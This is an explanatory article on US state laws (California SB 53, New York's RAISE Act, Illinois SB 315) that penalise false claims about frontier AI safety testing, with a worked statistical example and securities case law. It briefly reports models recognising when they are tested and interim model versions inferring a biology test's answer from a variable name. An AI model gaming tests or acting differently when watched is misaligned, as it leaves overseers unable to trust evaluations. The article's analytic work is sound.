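# Punishing False Claims About AI Testing or Judging the Tests Themselves

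## What does a test of an AI model show, and who vouches for it?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, test them before release for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without a person directing each step. This testing began as a voluntary promise, and governments have since started to write it into law in two ways. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on penalizing developers that make false or misleading claims about their testing or their handling of risk. The European Union's AI Act also lets a regulator decide, for the most capable models, whether the testing was good enough.

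The choice of route matters because a developer can report a test result accurately and still have shown very little.

### From a set of tasks to a claim about risk

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold, that supports a claim about risk. Testers cannot stage a catastrophe, so they use tasks that stand in for part of it, such as answering questions about a failed laboratory procedure or breaking into a piece of software. They run the model on the tasks, count its successes, compare the count with a worrying level, and draw a conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns this sequence into a checklist for developers who publish the results of chemical and biological tests. The checklist covers the threat, the number and type of questions, the grading, the effort to bring out the model's ability, the uncertainty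 in the score, a human comparison and the final interpretation, and a choice about any of these can change the conclusion.

Even the answer format can change what a test seems to show. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from o3, a model OpenAI released in spring 2025. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. In that version, the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version, with a slightly different question set, in which they had to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

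Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. It matters because a model that completes a dangerous task can evidently do it, but one that fails may still have the ability if testers haven't found the way to bring it out. Commercial models also refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like inability in the results. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for such a version on several biology tests, and SecureBio ran its own capability tests of Astra with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, but runs ordinary safety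 tests at the lowest setting, which most users get.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to one testing configuration if it doesn't say how testers elicited that ability.

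To interpret a score, a developer needs a threshold, the level of ability at which it says a model could pose a catastrophic risk and needs stronger safeguards. Thresholds often start as written descriptions. OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, for example, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Someone must then choose a score on a particular test to represent that description. In biology and chemistry, as Reed and colleagues note, the performance of human experts provides a natural cutoff, and a model that scores below it looks safe to rule out. Other tests have no such cutoff. For a new test of how well a model predicts the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, OpenAI combined a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the resulting figure only indicative.

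Scores can also overstate what a model can do. Astra got full marks on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warned that the result may be inflated because the model may have encountered old flaws in its training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had supplied and broke in using a different one it recalled. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. Models can score well on multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

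### An invented example

The following case is invented. A developer gives its new model 50 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. With one attempt per question and no extra training, the model answers 14 correctly (28%). Specialists average 40% on the same questions, and the developer uses that average as its threshold. The developer publishes the claim that "the model is below expert level". In a later run with stronger elicitation, the model answers 23 of the same questions correctly (46%).

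On the first run alone, the published sentence looks fair, because 28 is well short of 40. But 50 questions are a small sample of all those the testers might have asked, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different score. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing such results, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate, and criticises the usual practice of reporting that score without an error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already set out the statistics that testers need. When *evalci* re-analysed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

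A Wilson interval is a standard error bar for a proportion. Write p for the observed share (0.28), n for the number of questions (50) and z for the constant that gives 95% confidence (1.96). Then:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.296

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.121

The interval runs from about 17.5% to 42%, so the result does not rule out the threshold, the specialists' 40%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 40% would get 14 or fewer right about one time in nineteen. That is unlikely, but the chance is larger than one would want for a question about biological weapons. If the model had scored the same 28% on 200 questions, the interval would have run from about 22% to 35%, and the developer could have ruled out 40% with some confidence.

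This section uses the Wilson formula because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual textbook error bars, which rest on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the invented case, the textbook formula gives a range of 15.6% to 40.4%, which barely includes the threshold. Neither formula accounts for the uncertainty in the specialists' 40%, which is itself an estimate based on however many specialists the developer recruited.

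The later run raises a separate problem that more questions would not have fixed. An error bar measures chance variation under fixed testing conditions, not what the model could do with more attempts or more training. A developer could have asked 5,000 questions in the original way, reported a very narrow interval around 28%, and still missed most of the capability that the stronger run revealed.

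The later run doesn't prove the opposite of the published sentence either, because its interval runs from about 33% to 60%, which also includes the specialists' 40%. The best estimate has moved from below the specialists to above them, but nobody can tell for certain from these figures which side the model is on. The two runs do show that "the model is below expert level" had less support than its flat wording implies.

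### Where such claims appear, and who holds the evidence

California's SB 53 calls for claims about testing in three kinds of document (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies). A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including how it sets its thresholds. (A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.) With each new model, it must publish a transparency report, often called a system card or model card, that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of risk from models used inside the company. Those summaries are confidential and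 exempt from California's public records law. In Europe, developers that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

The invented sentence would appear in the transparency report, but the developer would keep almost all the evidence needed to judge it: the questions, the prompts, the record of each answer, any unreported runs, and the version of the model without its refusals. Bengio and colleagues list performance on internal evaluations among the things developers know and outsiders do not. SB 53 narrows this gap only a little, because it calls for summaries and lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as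 those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years, which at least preserves it for investigators.

Outsiders can seldom fill in what a developer's report leaves out. Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against the STREAM checklist. They found no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion. They had chosen these reports for being among the most detailed, though all three came out before the checklist existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons is loose because the humans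 took a harder version of the test.

A test can also have a flaw that only its developer is likely to find. One of OpenAI's biology tests asked a model which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling it that only one would. OpenAI read the transcripts and discovered that some interim versions of Astra had worked this out from the name of a variable in the test software. It retired the test and explained why. Readers could not have found the problem from the scores alone, and learned of it because OpenAI chose to publish it.

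There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Details of a weapons-related test may help the wrong people, and published questions can leak into the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in their reports. SecureBio's work on Astra is a more direct form of outside testing, although OpenAI reported the findings in its own system card. For the most part, then, the company that wants to release the model also vouches for the test. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what such arrangements have led to in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

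### Three questions for an enforcer

Suppose an enforcer (an attorney general, a regulator or a court) obtains the full file on the hypothetical model. It could ask the developer three questions, and the answers might not agree.

*Is the claim true and not misleading?* Here the enforcer compares the sentence with the facts. The developer made an unqualified claim about the model based on one run with one attempt per question. The enforcer would have to settle what "expert level" meant to readers, whether the 40% average captures it, and what the developer knew when it published, including whether it had yet seen the 46%. Misstatement liability, meaning legal penalties for materially false or misleading statements, depends on the answer to this question. A statement is material if it is important enough to affect the judgement of the people it addresses. The enforcer doesn't need a view on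 how a company ought to test a model, so it may have nothing to punish if the developer describes the same weak test more carefully.

*Did the developer do the testing it promised?* The enforcer compares what the developer did with what its own framework promised. If the framework promised repeated attempts and extra training before any conclusion about biology, the first run broke the promise, however one reads the published sentence. If it promised only to assess biological risk, the developer has probably kept its word. Such promises are enforceable under a framework compliance duty, which legally requires a developer to do what its published framework says. SB 53 contains one. This duty falls between a rule about statements and a judgement of the tests, because the enforcer examines what the developer did but measures it by a standard the developer wrote.

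That standard is often loose. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify important decisions, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores measure the written frameworks. A company may well test more thoroughly than its framework requires, but the duty would not oblige it to.

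Adequacy review is a judgement by a regulator or court on whether the testing was good enough for the decision it supported. In the invented case, the decision was to release a model without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The reviewer would have to decide whether 50 questions and one attempt were enough, whether the developer should have tried extra training, and whether the specialists' average was the right threshold. Neither the published sentence nor the framework settles these questions. A detailed report of the 14-out-of-50 run could earn a good mark on the STREAM reporting checklist, but that wouldn't settle them either, because McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that STREAM grades the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test.

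The later run makes the reviewer's task look easier than it usually is, because the 46% result clearly shows that the first attempt missed much of the model's ability. A reviewer who had only the 28% result would need to know enough about testing to suspect that a stronger attempt was worth making, and would need either the power to demand one or the means to run it.

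## What do the state laws punish, and what was removed from them?

SB 53 lets California's attorney general penalise a large developer for making a false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk, or for breaking the promises in its own framework. It contains no penalty for testing too weakly. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same design. Lawmakers in California and New York reached this design by removing stronger provisions from earlier versions.

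### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which risks

The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Nearly all the duties related to testing apply to large developers.

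The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only harm that reaches the required scale and comes about in one of three ways. The model may give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, harm to which the model made no material contribution, and lawful activity of the federal government.

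Under this definition, the law would normally not punish a false claim that a model gives sound medical advice, though other laws might apply. The definition does cover the invented example's claim that a model is "below expert level" at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, if readers take it as reassurance about biological weapons.

### A framework that the developer writes for itself

Under section 22757.12(a), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, four of which bear directly on testing: how it sets and assesses its thresholds, how it applies safeguards based on the results, how it reviews those results before releasing a model or using it widely in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The others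 include protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to incidents, and managing the risks of models used inside the company.

A developer meets the requirement by describing its approach to each topic. SB 53 sets no minimum number of test questions, no level of elicitation and no ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. One topic concerns outside standards, but the developer need only describe how it approaches incorporating them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators shortly before the bill passed, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could presumably act against a framework that skipped a topic, because failing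 to publish a compliant document is a violation, but a framework that covered all ten topics thinly would be much harder to challenge.

The words "comply with" create the framework compliance duty, but the developer can change its promises without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that had promised extra training that proved too slow or costly could drop the promise and explain why, but it would still be liable for any test it skipped while the promise was in force.

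Every frontier developer's transparency report must give basic facts about a new or substantially modified model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the other steps they took under the framework. A smaller developer whose model crosses the computing threshold therefore has no duty under SB 53 to report any safety testing.

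Even for large developers, the summaries cover only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework. In the invented example, the report would have to mention the stronger run (46% of questions correct) only if it counted as an assessment under the framework and took place before release. If the developer did the run a month after release, the reporting duty would not apply again until the company released another model or a substantially modified version of the same one. Until then, the run would matter mainly as evidence about the earlier claim.

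### Two bans on false statements

Section 22757.12(e) contains two bans. The broader one prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its ..." or about how it manages that risk. A company would breach this ban by wrongly claiming that its new model could not help anyone build a weapon. The other prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". A large developer would breach this ban by claiming to have run every test in its framework when it had skipped two, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

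Neither ban uses the word "knowingly" or is limited to the documents that the law requires. On a plain reading, both could cover a blog post or an interview. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, objected that this gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since a court might later call their statements misleading. The objection has some force for smaller frontier developers, which have no duty to discuss the subject. Large developers must publish their summaries, so they can't stay silent, but they could still say less in interviews.

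The good-faith exemption addresses part of that worry by protecting a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because a statement must meet both conditions, the exemption doesn't cover an honest developer with a poor basis for its claim, or a developer that made a plausible claim it knew to be false. This makes the ban stricter than a rule against lying. If the company in the invented example sincerely believed its model was below expert level, the exemption would still apply only if one attempt at each of 50 questions made that belief reasonable. The text of the exemption doesn't settle who must prove what in such a case.

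The bans do not mention omissions. A developer that leaves out a bad result is at risk under them only if the omission makes its other statements misleading, or if the result belonged in a summary that the law requires.

SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the passages that a developer blacks out of a published document. It does not cover the full record of testing, such as the prompts, the model's answers and unreported runs.

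### The penalty, and whom it misses

Under Section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is liable for a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a statement that breaches either ban, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

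The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty section covers only large ones. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earns $200 million a year and tells the public that the model cannot help with biological weapons, when its own tests show that it can, would break the law but face no penalty under that section. The ban may still have some effect, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact and protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting violations.

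For a developer that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share shrinks as its revenue grows. The section has no rule for counting violations, so a court might have to decide whether a false sentence that appears in a system card, a blog post and an interview is one violation or three.

The section provides only for monetary penalties. It gives the attorney general no express power to ask a court to make a developer correct a claim, repeat a test or withdraw a model. SB 53 itself provides for court orders only to protect whistleblowers.

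### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows SB 53 and repeats its two bans word for word, with the same good-faith exemption. The attorney general therefore does not have to show that a developer knew its statement was false. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the ban among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers, but the act, like California's, penalizes only large developers that break it.

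New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording gives its attorney general a somewhat better argument against a vague framework, but it still sets no standard for the tests.

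New York has also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to administer the act. Large developers must share the office's cost, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current statement on file disclosing their ownership and contact details. Developers must send the office summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months unless it agrees to another schedule. In California, developers can choose another reasonable schedule themselves.

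The office may also adopt any regulations it needs to implement the act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to make developers publish error bars or describe how they elicited a model's abilities. A rule on how many questions a test must contain, or how hard testers must try, would have weaker legal support, because the additional requirements that the act mentions concern information. Even so, the office could make New York's act more demanding over time without a new statute. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services make regulations on only one subject, the recognition of equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

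### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. The engrossed text of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the version that passed the first chamber, contains both bans and the good-faith exemption in wording almost identical to California's. It also requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

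Illinois's enacted law bans false statements from 1 January 2027, a year before the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports begin, according to the National Law Review (2026). During 2027, Illinois will forbid false claims about a framework that it does not yet require, although California already requires large developers to have one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also requires yearly outside audits from 2028, which California and New York do not.

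### What California took out

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. That bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. California's legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. SB 53 set out to put that report's recommendations into law.

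The bill was already much narrower than SB 1047, and lawmakers narrowed it again in 2025. The Assembly committee's analysis attributes the changes to opponents' concerns. By 5 September, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill, lawmakers had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added a good-faith exemption to the ban on false statements. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and replaced public risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services.

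The 2030 date for audits was a concession. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The bill then required a catastrophic risk to involve death or serious injury to more than 100 people. The enacted law lowered that number to 50, so at least one change broadened the law.

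The exemption makes it harder to punish a careless claim, and the loss of audits means fewer people outside the company can notice one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, contends that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

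### What New York took out

An early draft of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, went well beyond policing statements and required an independent audit every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, identified any failures to comply and signed a report, which the developer would have published with redactions. The draft also required each developer's safety protocol, the counterpart of today's framework, to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. That would have addressed the vague wording that makes many published frameworks hard to enforce.

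The legislature had dropped both provisions from the RAISE Act by the time it passed the bill in June 2025. The governor's later negotiations therefore did not remove the audits, though commentary on the act can give that impression.

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) was still much stronger than the current act. It forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, so courts would have had to decide case by case which risks were unreasonable.

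The ban applied to the decision to release a model, not to the tests, but nobody could have judged that decision without examining the tests closely. In the invented developer's case, New York's attorney general could have argued that releasing the model without stronger safeguards created an unreasonable risk, and the developer would have cited its 28% score in reply. The court would then have had to consider whether 50 questions and one attempt were enough to justify the release. This would have been adequacy review by a court instead of a regulator, and it could have happened even if the developer had published nothing misleading.

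The 2025 version also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed and five years afterwards. The attorney general could see the safety protocol on request, redacted only where federal law required it. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a court could also order a developer to act or to stop.

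When the bill passed the Senate, its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, compared it to a requirement for seatbelts and airbags (Gounardes (2025)). The comparison suited that version, which would have kept some models off the market, but the current act is more like a rule about honest labelling.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a follow-up law to amend it. Legislators introduced that law in January 2026, it passed the second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repealed the original article and replaced it with the present text, removing the ban on deployment, the duty to keep repeatable test records, the larger penalties and the court orders. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*,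 a report for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

The 2025 version's rule on statements punished a developer only if it "knowingly" made "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents that the act required. The current version drops the knowledge requirement and covers any statement about catastrophic risk, but it adds the good-faith exemption and no longer mentions omissions. New York's attorney general can now more easily bring a case against a developer that makes a careless claim in an interview, but may find it harder to bring one against a developer that deliberately leaves a bad result out of a report.

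| | California SB 53 | New York, passed June 2025 | New York, amended March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed for a false statement | No | Yes | No | No |
| Good-faith exemption | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Express mention of omissions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
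| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The case for policing statements

Supporters of these laws take the risks seriously. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes Wiener's office, which pointed to growing evidence in the *California Report* of severe harm from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The dispute is about what a legislature can usefully require now.

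*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the supporters' view. It is a report on how to implement SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma: AI changes so fast that a rule written too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one written too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose laws that generate evidence, which would help legislators write better rules later.

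The dilemma is especially hard for safety testing because the methods are still unreliable. A statute that required a particular test might require a bad one, and companies might do no more than pass it. A judge deciding whether a test was good enough would have few settled standards to apply. A ban on false statements avoids most of this difficulty because it can cover tests invented after the law passed.

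Supporters also cite the developers' expertise. Singer and colleagues point out that the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims, an idea they credit to the *California Report*. In the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature similarly hopes that an open body of evidence will protect consumers while drawing on industry expertise and recognising companies with leading safety practices. It says the law makes reporting compulsory because not all major developers reported consistently or fully enough, although they already published frameworks voluntarily.

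The choice also won support that a stricter bill might not have had. The Assembly committee's analysis lists Anthropic, a company that SB 53 regulates, among the bill's supporters, alongside civil society, labour and AI safety groups. Several technology and business associations still opposed the bill or wanted further changes, although some may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, according to the analysis.

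The argument that the science is immature is strongest against New York's ban on deployment. Under a rule against "unreasonable risk", courts would have had to settle a question on which specialists disagree, with large penalties at stake. Supporters of the ban could reply that courts often apply standards of reasonableness to unfamiliar technology, and that even a vague standard can catch a reckless release. Much depends on whether judges, with the help of expert witnesses, could tell a weak test from a strong one, and nobody has tried this with a frontier model.

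The same argument does much less to justify the other removals. A developer can keep records that let others repeat its tests without anyone deciding what a good test is, and supporters hope to gather this kind of evidence. The audits that New York's legislature dropped would have gone further, because auditors would also have had to consider the ban on unreasonable risk. But an audit that only checks whether a company kept its own promises needs competent auditors, not an agreed science of testing. California's earlier plan to delay audits until 2030 allowed for the shortage of such auditors. In both states, these provisions seem to have been removed more to win industry's agreement than because of the supporters' reasoning.

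It is also uncertain how much evidence the laws will produce. From January 2027, SB 53 requires yearly public reports on serious incidents and on disclosures by employees, and yearly recommendations on whether to update the definitions that decide which companies and models it covers. Neither the reports nor the recommendations have to assess how well developers test their models. New York's office has more freedom, because its yearly report, starting in 2028, must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with any changes to the act that it recommends.

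Singer and colleagues call the present law a first step that should not be the last, and they want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Their position deserves weight because many of them have worked closely on the subject, although some have since moved to organizations with a stake in it, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services.

Congress may pass the later rules that supporters hope for. In July 2026, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the National Law Review describes as combining model cards, risk-management frameworks and independent audits with a uniform national standard meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If the bill passed in that form, the state laws might provide evidence for a stricter national law, or they might be pre-empted before they had produced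 much evidence.

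## What would an attorney general have to prove?

SB 53's ban on false statements has applied since January 2026, and as of mid-November 2026 there appears to be no public record of a penalty or court ruling under it. The equivalent bans in New York and Illinois start in 2027. Anyone predicting how a case would go has to rely on the wording of SB 53 and on older laws against misleading statements, mostly about securities and advertising. Judges applying those laws have spent decades on questions that SB 53 leaves open, such as when an honest opinion is misleading. But their decisions interpret other statutes, and no court is bound to follow them when interpreting SB 53.

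To win a penalty, California's attorney general must show that a large frontier developer made a materially false or misleading statement on a covered subject. A case about testing would then probably depend on whether the good-faith exemption applies.

### A statement about catastrophic risk

A developer might argue that its statement had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, so the developer could contend that its model posed no such risk and that its statement was only about a laboratory quiz. The argument seems weak because the ban also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and assessing a model for dangerous abilities is a topic every framework must address. Section 5 of the act, in AGORA's copy, also directs courts to interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes.

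Vague statements are a more serious obstacle. In securities and consumer cases, judges often dismiss claims based on "puffery", praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. "We take safety extremely seriously" would probably qualify, but "We gave the model ten attempts at every question" would not, because anyone with the records can check it. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by describing its tests precisely than by praising them in general terms, which is a problem for a law meant to encourage disclosure.

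### What makes a statement false or misleading

False claims about procedure, such as claiming to have run every promised test, are the easiest to prove because the attorney general needs little more than the developer's records.

Claims about what a model can do are harder, because the truth may be uncertain. The invented developer's model scored 28%, then 46% with stronger elicitation, against a specialist average of 40%. The later score does not establish to a scientist's usual standard that "the model is below expert level" was false. In a California civil case, though, the plaintiff normally has to show only that a fact is more likely true than not. Suppose a statistician starts with no view about the model's true success rate, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing 23 correct answers out of 50, the statistician would calculate:

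P(true rate > 40%) = P(X ≤ 23), where X follows a binomial distribution with 51 trials and success rate 0.4, ≈ 0.81

An expert witness could therefore testify that the sentence was probably false, even though the error bar around 46% includes 40%. The developer's lawyers would reply that the expert treats the specialists' average as exact and takes "the model" to mean the model under strong elicitation, while ordinary users would get something closer to the first run. These objections might well make the 81% less persuasive to a judge.

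The attorney general doesn't have to win that argument, because a statement can mislead without being false. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a unanimous US Supreme Court decision, distinguishes half-truths from pure silence. Macquarie, which owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil and other products, did not discuss an approaching international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. Investors sued when demand for storage fell. The Court held that pure silence cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule against misleading statements to investors, even when a separate regulation required the company to disclose the information. The investors had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

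If a California court adopted the same distinction, much would depend on when the invented developer did its second run. If it already had the 46% result when it published "below expert level", it told a half-truth. If it had instead published nothing about biology, it would have made no statement that the ban could cover, though it might have breached the separate duty to publish summaries.

Developers often present conclusions about risk as opinions, and *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) addresses when an opinion is false or misleading. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out material facts about its basis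 that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

Kagan also set limits. Readers know that an opinion usually involves weighing evidence on both sides, so a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues disagreed with him. Investors who sue must point to particular facts about what the company did or knew, and the Court acknowledged that this is not easy.

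The same reasoning applies to a system card. "We believe the model is below expert level" implies that someone seriously tried to find out. If the developer asked each question only once, didn't try to elicit the model's full ability and knew that its own staff considered the result unreliable, the sentence could mislead even if its author believed it. It probably wouldn't mislead if one of seven testers had misgivings. The comparison with *Omnicare* is also closer than most because the provision at issue there, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, does not require investors to prove that the issuing company intended to deceive.

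A California judge might start with the state's own Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The usual test is whether members of the public are likely to be deceived. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a dispute over Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories, the state's Supreme Court explained that the law covers true statements that tend to deceive. Nike's statements resemble a developer's claims about testing in that the company was describing its own operations to people who could not inspect them.

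### Important to whom?

The ban covers only statements that are *materially* false or misleading. The leading definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had to tell shareholders before they voted to sell its assets to its largest investor. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote, meaning that the missing fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court worried that a lower bar would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia.

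A shareholder decides how to vote or whether to sell, but SB 53 does not say who the reasonable reader of a system card is or what that reader has to decide. A hospital choosing software, an official planning for emergencies and a biosecurity researcher would weigh the same sentence differently. The researcher knows how little 50 multiple-choice questions can show, while a member of the public may read "below expert level" as a conclusion about the model itself. Because the act's stated purpose is to inform both government and the public, a court could ask whether the statement would matter to a reasonable member of either audience, which would favour the attorney general.

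The "total mix" test also gives careful developers some protection. If the transparency report states on page 90 that testers asked 50 questions once each, the developer can argue that readers already had the fact that weakened its headline claim. The success of that argument would depend on how plainly the report disclosed the fact, and perhaps on whether the court expects an ordinary reader to read that far.

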